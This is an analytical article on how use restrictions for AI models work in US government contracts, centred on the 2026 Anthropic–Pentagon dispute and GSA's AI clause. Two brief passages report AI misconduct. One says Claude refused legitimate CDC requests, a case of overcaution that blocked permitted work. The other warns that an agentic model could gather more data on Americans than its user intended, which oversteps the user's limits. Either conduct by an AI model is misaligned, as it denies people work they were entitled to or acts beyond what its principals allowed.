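# Enforceable use restrictions for general-purpose AI in government contracts

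## What makes a use restriction in a government contract enforceable?

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids the buyer to use a product in a stated way. Software companies have written such terms for decades, and companies that sell large AI models usually publish a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that may or may not become part of a given contract. These terms matter more when the buyer is a government, because a government can wiretap people, jail them and go to war. In the United States, they became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted to keep two restrictions on the military's use of it: one against mass surveillance of Americans, and one against lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets with no human decision in between). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration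 calls the Department of War, wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the government use the product for any legal purpose.

Suppose a lab sells a model to an interior ministry under a contract that contains the words "not for mass surveillance". An analyst at the ministry buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, covering most of one city, then loads the records and asks the model which phones were at three particular protests and where those phones are at night. Has the ministry broken the contract, and if so, what are the consequences?

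The restriction may well have no effect here. The analyst will point out that the question concerned three protests and a few hundred people, too few to count as "mass." The ministry's lawyers will add that the purchase was legal. In the United States it generally would be: Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that the law lets authorities buy commercially available information from data brokers. The lab may never hear about the query. If it does, it needs a contract term that gives it the right to act, and its contract may be with a cloud company rather than the ministry. These are separate gaps, and a drafter can close one and leave the rest open.

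### Why general-purpose models are harder to restrict

The design of most products limits much of what they can be used for. A police force can abuse a license plate reader, but the seller knows roughly what the abuse would look like and can write a ban that covers it. A large language model has the same text interface whether the user is translating a letter, fixing payroll code or sorting a list of possible targets. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced its awards to four AI labs, its head, Doug Matty, said he expected the technology to be used for warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems (CDAO, 2025).

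The allowed uses are also very similar to the forbidden ones. The best public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. By January 2026 the usage policy for defense work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans. If the analyst's query about the three protests named a foreign city instead, the software would do exactly the same thing, but the use might be permitted. The difference is whose records they are and what the office does with the answer, neither of which is a feature of the product.

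Agents make use restrictions harder to enforce. With access to tools, Claude can carry out a task without step-by-step direction, so one instruction may lead to many separate uses, including some the user did not have in mind. Anthropic told the Pentagon that in surveillance work, the model could end up collecting more information about Americans than its user intended.

A lab can partly build a use restriction into the model itself by training it to refuse some requests. But a refusal depends on the text of the prompt, which often doesn't show who is asking or why, so it can block legitimate users. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix this.

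The better argument for technical limits concerns where the model runs. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under its contract, because the Pentagon can reach them only through the cloud and such weapons would need the model on the device itself. If that holds, it is a real design limit and worth more than a promise. But it does not restrict the analyst, whose work can run in the cloud. For that work, OpenAI relies on its contract wording, its own cleared staff, and classifiers, which are programs that scan traffic for forbidden uses. A classifier may well catch a crude request to track a named American. It will have more trouble with a spreadsheet of anonymous phone identifiers, for the same reason that the model had trouble with the public health agency.

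### Who signs, and with whom

Government use of a general-purpose AI model usually involves four parties. The lab trains the model, and either a cloud host runs it or a prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract with the agency) builds it into a larger system. The agency pays for it, and the end user, who may be an analyst, an officer or a contractor's employee, types the prompts. A contract ordinarily binds only those who entered into it, so a promise the cloud host makes to the lab does not by itself bind the agency.

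Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. After that, Anthropic could not see prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

The way the government buys a product determines who signs what. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, described the main purchasing routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* She starts from the point that contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products.

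- Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US government buying. Part 12 of the FAR, the most common path for AI, treats a model as commercial software, so the vendor's standard terms, usage policy included, are the starting point, and the agency has to bargain for anything broader. Part 15 lets the agency negotiate tailored terms, but it is slow, and agencies often avoid it for AI.
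- On the GSA schedule, the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates one master agreement and other agencies order from it. They inherit whatever restrictions GSA accepted or struck out, and they have little authority to change them.
- Other transaction agreements are deals, often for prototypes, outside the FAR. They come with no default terms on use, so everything depends on what the two sides write. The Pentagon used this route for its 2025 awards to the AI labs.
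- Access through another company's platform needs no contract between agency and lab. The agency buys the platform, or upgrades an office software license it already has, and the model comes inside. Pentagon staff could reach AI models this way through Ask Sage, a platform the Army uses, and through Maven Smart System, one of the department's data platforms. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partner platforms too, and it was those partners who agreed to the usage policy.

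A lab can sell through several of these routes at once. By August 2025, Anthropic was selling through a Pentagon agreement, a GSA agreement and partner platforms, so whether the government was allowed to use Claude for a given purpose depended on which contract the user was working under.

The routes also differ in how much the public can see. Other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the federal spending website, as Jack Poulson noted in a newsletter report on OpenAI's work for US Cyber Command. The Intercept (2026) needed a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit to get the paperwork behind the 2025 awards, and many of the more than 400 pages it obtained were heavily redacted. Much of what outsiders know about the wording therefore comes from leaks or from excerpts the companies chose to publish.

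### Four tests for a restriction

Whatever the route, four tests distinguish a binding use restriction from one that is only aspirational. They are practical questions to ask about a clause, and no court applies them as a doctrine. Each test below includes an example that fails it.

1. Does the restriction reach the actual user? "The Licensee shall not use the model for mass surveillance" fails if the only licensee is the cloud host.
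2. Could an outsider tell whether the user broke it? OpenAI's first published terms fail, or come close to failing, with a ban on "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", because a judge would have to decide how much constraint is enough.
3. Can anyone who would object discover a breach? The ban on mass surveillance of Americans in Anthropic's defense usage policy fails: Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.
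4. Does a breach have a consequence? Google's reported clause fails: its AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, while another term denies Google any right to control or veto lawful government decisions.

That last wording comes from Reuters, which was relaying a report by The Information and could not verify it.

A restriction has to pass all four tests. Suppose the lab in the ministry example contracts with the ministry directly, and the drafters replace "mass surveillance" with a ban on running the model over location records of more than a hundred residents without a court order. The clause now binds the analyst's employer, and any outsider with the facts could tell whether the analyst broke it. But if the work happens on a classified network that the lab cannot see into, no one with an interest in objecting will have the facts, and the careful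 drafting will do little to make the restriction enforceable.

Discovery looks like the hardest of the four in defense work. The court found that Anthropic's limits were "purely contractual," meaning the company could not enforce them by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. OpenAI claims to have solved this problem. It runs the cloud deployment and says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines. The claim is plausible, but much depends on whether the customer can have the filters changed. Google's reported agreement requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks.

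A clause can pass the tests whether it forbids a lot or a little. Tillipman separates a restriction's scope from its enforceability, which answers the common complaint that OpenAI's contract is worthless because it mostly restates existing law. She agrees that the published excerpt gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit lawful uses, but restating the law in a contract can change the remedies. OpenAI generally could not go to court over a violation of someone else's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. It could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own agreement, and OpenAI says it could then terminate, though it has not published how much notice it would have to give or what chance the government would have to fix the problem first. On this view, Anthropic's restrictions were wider and harder to check, while OpenAI's are narrower and,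 if its account of the deployment is right, easier to check.

A restriction that passes all four tests gives a private company real power over a government, which was the Pentagon's complaint. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A ban that the department can lift only by calling the vendor is about as enforceable as a ban can be, but a military would understandably not want one during a war. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move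 to another supplier if it disliked the terms. That offer is a decent answer to the charge of a veto as long as another supplier exists, but a weaker one if every supplier insists on the same terms, which was far from the case in 2026.

### The dispute in dates

- On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.
- On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that, as Defense One (2026) reported, gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.
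- On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company refused.
- On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain systems on national security grounds.
- On February 28 OpenAI published terms from its own Pentagon agreement, built on "all lawful purposes", and on March 2 it added wording about domestic surveillance.
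- On April 28 came the report that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose", and by early May, according to Fortune (2026), xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.
- On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California held that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.
- On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation under a different statute by two votes to one, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

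## Which terms prevail when a vendor's usage policy conflicts with procurement rules?

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum and Anthropic's usage policy were both meant to settle in advance what a contract would allow, but neither binds the other side by itself. A usage policy binds the buyer only if the contract makes it a term, and a memorandum from the Secretary of Defense instructs only the secretary's own staff. The buyer's obligations come from the contract's text, much of which federal procurement rules fix before anyone negotiates.

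Suppose a civilian agency buys a chat assistant from a vendor whose usage policy forbids tracking people's movements without their consent. The agency has accepted that ban only if the policy became part of the contract along with the license and nothing else in the contract outranks it.

### How a usage policy becomes a term

The default rule favors the vendor. An agency that buys commercial software takes it under the license the vendor customarily gives the public, provided that the license is consistent with federal law and otherwise meets the government's needs. For decades this rule was in section 12.212 of the FAR, and the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR has a nearly identical one. The rationale was that the government should buy an ordinary product roughly as other customers do, and so accept the usage policy they accept.

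The section number may have changed, because regulators have been rewriting the FAR since an executive order of April 2025. GSA's *MAS Refresh 30 Clause and Provision Changes* (2025) cites that order as a basis for changes to GSA's own contracts. *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, by the law firm Schwabe, explains that the FAR Council, which issues the regulation, first replaced each part with interim text and then began proposing permanent rules. Going by that account and the list in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026), the first twenty parts, proposed in June 2026, did not include Part 12, on commercial buying. Contracts signed in 2026 may therefore carry the old rule under a new number. The substance of the rule appears to have survived, since Tillipman's account of the purchasing routes still begins from the vendor's standard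 terms. In March 2026 GSA was also still using the old number, 552.212-4, for its version of the clause that ranks a contract's documents.

In practice, a vendor's usage policy becomes part of the contract only if the vendor's license includes or refers to it and a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the agency, accepts that license. An analyst who clicks "I agree" on a login screen has no such authority. Vendors revise their usage policies by changing a web page, but GSA's standard terms have long barred software vendors from making material changes to their licenses on their own after award. If a vendor adds a ban on predictive policing in the second year of a contract, the ban is unlikely to bind an agency that accepted the first year's policy.

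Federal law automatically makes some license terms unenforceable. The best-known example is the open-ended indemnity, a customer's promise to cover the vendor's losses. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so under the FAR such a promise does not bind the government even if an employee clicked to accept it. GSA's list of unenforceable terms also includes automatic renewals and a vendor's right to cut off service unilaterally over an alleged breach. Neither the FAR provision nor GSA's list covers restrictions on use, which fits Tillipman's point that contractors impose them routinely. A ban on surveillance is more likely to be defeated by the proviso about the government's needs or by the ranking of documents.

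### How a usage policy loses

A contract for a commercial product usually consists of several documents, and the order of precedence determines which one takes precedence when two conflict. Before the rewrite, the FAR's standard commercial clause, 52.212-4, ranked the schedule of supplies and services, which lists what the agency is buying, first. Certain paragraphs of the clause itself, on matters such as disputes and payment, ranked second, and a separate clause listing the applicable statutes ranked third. Software licenses ranked fourth, ahead of the remaining boilerplate.

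The ranking matters only where two documents are inconsistent. If the schedule in the example reads "AI assistant, 500 users", it doesn't contradict the ban on tracking, so the ban stands, but if it reads "AI assistant for locating people from phone records", the schedule prevails. Most purchase descriptions are more like the first, so a usage policy can remain in a federal contract for years without being overridden.

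An "any lawful use" clause replaces that silence with a conflict. If a higher-ranking document lets the agency use the product for every lawful purpose, it overrides all vendor bans on lawful uses, even if it doesn't name them. Locating people from purchased phone records is generally lawful in the United States, so the clause would override the ban in the example. A ban on unlawful tracking would survive because the clause permits only lawful uses.

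A vendor that wants to keep a restriction therefore needs to get it into the schedule, or into a negotiated term that expressly overrides the general permission. If a general permission and a specific ban have the same rank, courts usually read the ban as an exception to the permission. That helps the vendor, but a sentence stating which one controls is easy to add and would avoid relying on a judge's interpretation.

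### When the agency's contract is with someone else

Many federal clauses require a prime contractor to copy the government's terms into its subcontracts, a practice called "flow-down." No general rule requires the prime to pass an AI lab's usage policy up to the agency. Unless the prime includes the policy in its offer and the agency accepts it, the policy does not bind the agency, and the lab can enforce it only against the prime. Anthropic faced this risk wherever the Pentagon used Claude through a partner's platform.

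A prime contractor may owe the agency and the AI provider contradictory promises. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a small prime contractor that gets API access through a click-through contract the provider will not negotiate. If this contractor grants the government any lawful use, it grants rights that the provider never gave it. An order of precedence settles which terms prevail between the contractor and the agency, but the provider is not a party to their contract. The provider can still hold the contractor to the usage policy, while the agency holds it to the "any lawful use" clause.

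A small firm can do little about this, but a large one can press the lab for a government version without the policy or build on another model. Either way, the lab would probably face pressure from lost customers rather than from the law.

### The Pentagon's instruction and other transaction agreements

Hegseth's memorandum set a July 8, 2026 deadline for putting "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. For purchases under Part 12, the simplest reading is that this instruction states a need. The customary license prevails only if it otherwise meets the government's needs, and a department that has declared a need for every lawful use can treat a narrower license as falling short. On that reading, the memorandum is consistent with the rule favoring commercial terms because it relies on the rule's proviso. The department still has to persuade the vendor to sign, and a vendor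 that refuses loses the sale.

The proviso fits needs identified for a particular purchase better than it fits one formula for all purchases, which weakens the argument. An office that uses a model to summarize maintenance logs, for example, has no evident need to use it for every lawful purpose. But a vendor would gain little by raising this objection, since an agency that cannot override a license can decline to buy.

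Other transaction agreements have no default terms on use, so they leave more to bargaining. They also have no standard ranking of documents, so parties that include both a ban and a general permission have to say which one controls. A lab with leverage can get a restriction that no ordinary contract would contain and have it ranked above every other term, but a lab without leverage can't fall back on its standard terms. The memorandum reduces the department's freedom to bargain, because its negotiators now have a required phrase. Since these agreements often cover prototypes, a lab that wins a restriction may have to negotiate it again when the department moves to a production contract.

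### GSA's clause, from March to October 2026

GSA tried to do for much of the government what the memorandum did for the Pentagon, then largely gave up. On March 6, 2026, it published draft clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for contracts that buy AI through GSA, including orders from Pentagon offices. GSA planned to add the clause to existing schedule contracts within weeks through a mass modification, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

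Despite the title, GSA's draft went well beyond data security. It would have given the government an irrevocable license for every lawful government purpose. Two sentences addressed precedence. One placed the clause in the schedule of supplies and services, the highest-ranking document, and the other provided that the clause would override any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or its AI provider.

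GSA also wrote that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies, but added that this did not require retraining the model or altering its weights (the numbers set during training). A lab would have had to remove a filter that blocks prompts about surveillance, because the filter is a separate program that the lab chose to run. If the model had learned in training to decline such prompts, the lab could have left it unchanged. This would have given labs some reason to move their restrictions out of filters, which they can adjust for one customer, and into the model, which is harder to adjust.

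The data rules would have weakened whatever restrictions remained. GSA defined government data to include prompts, outputs and logs, and allowed vendors to use it only to perform and support the contract or as a contracting officer authorized. It also required "eyes off" handling, with human review only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, which did not include checking whether an agency had broken the usage policy.

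The draft's only exception let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the license and the data rules. A vendor could have asked the ordering agency to write a ban on mass surveillance into the order as a change to the license. But it would have needed the agency's agreement for each order, and attaching its usage policy to its quote would have had no effect.

The law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) pointed out that the license matched one of the conditions Anthropic had resisted in its dispute with the Pentagon. Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) highlighted that GSA had left out any reference to vendors' standard commercial terms, which its schedule contracts typically include. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the prime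 contractor would be responsible for AI providers that were not its subcontractors.

GSA extended the comment period from March 20 to April 3. In its notice of the planned changes to the schedule, GSA (2026) promised to consider the comments but not to respond to them formally. The draft gives no reason for the lawful-purpose license. By contrast, its requirements that a model be truthful and ideologically neutral carry out an executive order and White House guidance on "unbiased AI principles".

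The revised draft of June 17 dropped both the lawful-purpose license and the duty not to refuse. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the new license as covering use within the contract's own purposes and scope. This was the most important change for vendors' restrictions, because a license limited to the contract's scope does not contradict a ban on tracking people unless the contract is for tracking people. The usage policy therefore again loses only where it conflicts with a specific term.

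Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) listed further concessions, including written notice and a chance to cure before the government terminates a contract for cause. This protects a vendor accused of a breach but gives it no remedy when the government breaks a restriction. GSA said in its Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it was asking for feedback again because the issue is complex and it wanted to hear more before acting.

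Industry was only partly satisfied. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but objected that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not meet the flow-down duties (PSC, 2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that those duties ran through the whole supply chain and reached firms that might not be party to the prime contract. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to preserve standard commercial terms, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement similarly complained in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft still departed from common commercial practice. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. All of these commenters sell to the government or represent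 firms that do, and their main worries were cost, intellectual property and liability. Their comments helped people hoping to preserve limits on surveillance mostly by accident, because a vendor's standard terms limit both its liability and how its product is used.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September. It used a class deviation, a change to its acquisition rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking, according to Will's FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and GSA made it mandatory from October 19. Officers may also choose to add it to existing contracts. A spokesperson said GSA was trying to reduce duplicative compliance burdens, clarify definitions and improve "commercial workability". GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in an update set for November 6,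 according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking with public comment is to follow, but in October GSA had not announced dates.

The final clause keeps the precedence rule, so where it applies, it still overrides conflicting vendor policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. Will mentions no change since June that would restore the lawful-purpose license, so a usage policy that forbids mass surveillance should still apply unless the contract requires the forbidden work. The clause now covers document and productivity tools that include AI, which matters because agencies often get a model by upgrading office software. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, where the lab's usage policy binds the contractor like any other customer.

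GSA also narrowed the flow-down, so the duties now reach a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia had urged a similar limit, writing that obligations should follow "the data, not the model's authorship". The duties would ordinarily not reach a company that only publishes a model's weights, which a prime contractor then runs on its own servers.

The final clause's data rules could still weaken a vendor's restrictions. They protect "government usage context", meaning records generated by the government's use of the AI that reveal how the government works or support an inference about its nonpublic activities. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar definition, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that it helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and undermining the product. A filter's log showing that one office repeatedly asks the AI to follow named people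 seems clearly to qualify. Service providers may access government data only as far as necessary to perform the contract, so a vendor would have to argue that enforcing its own usage policy counts as performance, and an agency could reasonably disagree. A vendor that wants to check compliance should therefore negotiate an express right to use those logs for that purpose, in the same document as the ban.

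## What do the AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 forbid, and in what words?

A ban that survives the ranking of documents still forbids only what its words cover, and the wording of the Pentagon's AI contracts differs considerably between vendors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all publicly opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and for autonomous weapons (Google adds "without appropriate human oversight"), but their contract terms range from a flat prohibition to something closer to a stated preference.

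### Which texts are public

No complete contract is public. Outsiders know Anthropic's two prohibitions from the company's statements and from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which summarized them in one line. OpenAI published excerpts it had chosen. On March 2 it added more wording that the two sides had agreed on but not yet formally signed, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

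Google's wording leaked to The Information, and most people know it from a Reuters summary that The Jerusalem Post carried. The Next Web reported that Google confirmed signing a deal, but Google has not published the text. For xAI, the only wording available is Fortune's description, "any lawful purpose". In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full text of the agreements with all eight vendors the Pentagon announced on May 1. She complained that the department had told Congress nothing about their substance except that they cover lawful operational use on classified systems.

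The papers that The Intercept obtained by lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reveal less about restrictions than their length suggests. Most of the pages concern the prototype deals of July 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reported that all four deals, including Anthropic's, describe work on refining models for areas such as "autonomous systems". A contract could use that phrase and still ban lethal autonomous warfare. By September, the only agreement on classified work that the government had released was OpenAI's amendment of February 27, with its entire "System Oversight" section blacked out. The xAI and Google papers contain no such section, but this proves little because the government had not yet released those companies' classified agreements.

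One of the released papers, an amendment labeled P00003, may not be a contract. It would have OpenAI supply models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the request covered only final, executed documents and that nothing on the paper marks it as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that it was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. Some days after that, the lawyer told the reporters that the paper "was not the final version of that document". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase about refusal rates and removed it when the company objected.

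A page that both sides signed on February 6 shows that they agreed on some version of P00003, but not which one. The Pentagon denied only that the phrase is in "any active" contract, which would be true even if a superseded amendment had contained it. Until the government produces the text it calls correct, the paper is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but poor evidence of what OpenAI signed.

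| Vendor and date | General permission | Surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, usage policy for defense work, to early 2026 | No any lawful use clause | Prohibits "mass surveillance of Americans" | Prohibits "lethal autonomous warfare" | Court's summary; company statements |
| OpenAI, February 28, 2026 | "all lawful purposes" | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | No independent direction of such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Excerpts that OpenAI published |
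| OpenAI, added March 2, 2026 | Unchanged | "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" | Unchanged | Excerpts that OpenAI published; unsigned at that date, per Axios |
| Google, April 2026 | "any lawful government purpose" | "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance | The same words, with "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Leak to The Information |
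| xAI, February 2026 | "any lawful purpose" | Secret | Secret | Press description |
| Nvidia, May 2026 | "lawful operational use" | Reportedly nothing beyond US law | Reportedly nothing beyond US law; covers weapons development | Pentagon statement; one anonymous source |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Reflection, Oracle, May 2026 | "lawful operational use" | Secret | Secret | Pentagon statement |

### Prohibitions that hold even where the law allows the use

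Anthropic's position in the negotiations was to allow every lawful use except two. It repeated this in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), after Hegseth announced the designation. A listed prohibition like this matters only where the law permits the use. Amodei (2026) justified such a prohibition in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, arguing that mass surveillance built on purchased records is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. An analyst who runs a model over a year of purchased phone records for a whole city might therefore break Anthropic's rule without breaking any law.

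In the memo that justified the supply chain risk designation, Emil Michael objected that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". That is accurate, and adding limits beyond the law seems to be the purpose of an enumerated prohibition.

The prohibition is only as strong as the definitions of its terms, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), pointed out in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that "domestic mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law. Its definition in Anthropic's contract is not public. Amodei's statement defines fully autonomous weapons narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Suppose an operator approves a list of forty vehicles in the morning, and a swarm of drones spends the afternoon finding and destroying them, with the AI deciding which vehicles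 match the list. Anthropic might well object, but the department would have a decent argument that, because the operator approved the list, humans were not "entirely" out of the loop.

The Pentagon's counteroffer would have undone a ban with a few words. Its draft, which Mowshowitz attributes to Michael, had the department promise to "ensure appropriate human oversight is in place" and to retain the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw "as appropriate" as a loophole. If the department decided that an override switch was inappropriate, for example because an enemy might get hold of it, the promise would no longer require one. Amodei told Michael that the draft language seemed to "completely remove our redlines", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Michael called the guardrails "just not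 workable" and rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

Even so, the Pentagon may have been willing to accept some enumerated prohibitions. Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, reports that the department was ready at the end to drop most uses of "as appropriate", and that the two sides still disagreed about bulk analysis of third-party and public data about Americans. The court record is consistent with his account at least on how close they were. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

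### What an any lawful use clause adds

A contract clause that only restates the law forbids nothing new, because an agency has to obey the law whether or not the contract requires it to. The clause may give the vendor a remedy of its own, as Tillipman argued.

The clause mostly affects the vendor. It overrides the vendor's usage policy and may also limit how the vendor builds the product. Mowshowitz says both sides of the Anthropic talks believed that a company that has promised all lawful uses would break its contract by designing safeguards to refuse lawful requests. He does not vouch for that reading, but it is at least plausible, so a vendor that plans to rely on its filters should have the contract state whether they may refuse lawful requests.

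Nvidia's agreement is the clearest. A person familiar with it told Bloomberg that Nvidia had agreed not to impose any usage policy or model license that restricts the department beyond US law and constitutional authority (report carried by Advisor Perspectives, 2026). The agreement also covers the development of autonomous weapons. It requires the department to respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights under the law when using the models, which the department must do anyway. These terms closely match Hegseth's January memorandum, which calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (quoted in Notebookcheck).

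The word "lawful" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice, the government's own lawyers decide first. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers, gives an example from the War on Terror. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel took the view that the president had inherent power to authorize bulk collection of phone and internet records without a warrant. Many department officials threatened to resign over the program, which later moved under statute and court supervision until Congress ended it. While the lawyers' opinion stood, a vendor with an "any lawful use" clause would have had little ground for refusing to help.

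According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said both that it is not up to OpenAI to interpret the law and that the company would refuse an unconstitutional order even if the department considered it legal. A company can defend either view, but it can act on the second only if its contract lets it refuse an order while the two sides disagree about whether it is legal.

### Bans that borrow their content from law or policy

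OpenAI's February terms name forbidden uses, as enumerated prohibitions do, but the scope of each ban is set outside the contract. The clearest example is the sentence that keeps the system out of domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Posse Comitatus Act keeps the US military out of most civilian policing. Because the sentence bans only what the law already forbids, it has the same effect as an any lawful use clause.

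The weapons clause works in the same way. OpenAI's announced red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", but under the contract, the system will not "independently direct" such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control, and it is not clear that any rule does. Warren notes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare.

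That leaves department policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its standard is looser than human control. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The Astral Codex Ten post notes that the US government has called "appropriate" a "flexible term" whose meaning can differ across weapon systems, domains of warfare and operational contexts.

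Suppose the Navy wants a model to choose targets for a group of drone boats guarding a strait. Officials might decide that the appropriate level of judgment is a commander's decision to send the boats out, with written rules on what they may attack. The directive then does not require a person to approve each shot, so the condition in OpenAI's clause is not met and the model may direct the boats. If officials decide instead that a person must approve each shot, the clause forbids the model to fire alone, but so does the department's own policy. Either way, the clause adds no restriction beyond that policy. OpenAI's ban on automating other high-stakes decisions is limited in the same way, because it covers only decisions that already require a human's approval "under the same authorities".

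The firmest sentence in the weapons clause cites the directive and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before the department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. Someone with access to the records could check whether the tests took place. Testing makes a weapon more reliable, which addresses one of Amodei's two objections to autonomous weapons, but not his other objection, that they lack the judgment of trained troops.

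OpenAI's cloud-only deployment is a weaker safeguard against autonomous weapons than the company claims. The Astral Codex Ten post points out that people already steer drones remotely, and a model in a data center could do the same. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic thought the cloud limit made no difference, because any such use would run in the cloud anyway. The limit does exclude weapons that have to keep working after they lose their connection, which is useful but falls well short of ruling out autonomous weapons.

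### Does OpenAI's contract fix the law as it stood at signing?

The department can rewrite its own directives, so a ban that depends on them can change when they do. OpenAI responds that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the department's use must meet the current standards even if the rules later change. The published wording mostly does not support this claim.

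Only the sentence on testing cites a dated rule, Directive 3000.09 of January 25, 2023. The general permission refers to "applicable law" and the weapons ban applies where policy "requires" human control, both without a date. The privacy sentence lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, an executive order and "applicable DoD directives". The years in that list are parts of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both acts many times, and a lawyer who cites the 1978 act today means the act as amended. If the department replaced Directive 3000.09 next year, OpenAI would have a good argument that the 2023 testing rules still applied to its models, but a much weaker argument that the other rules had not changed.

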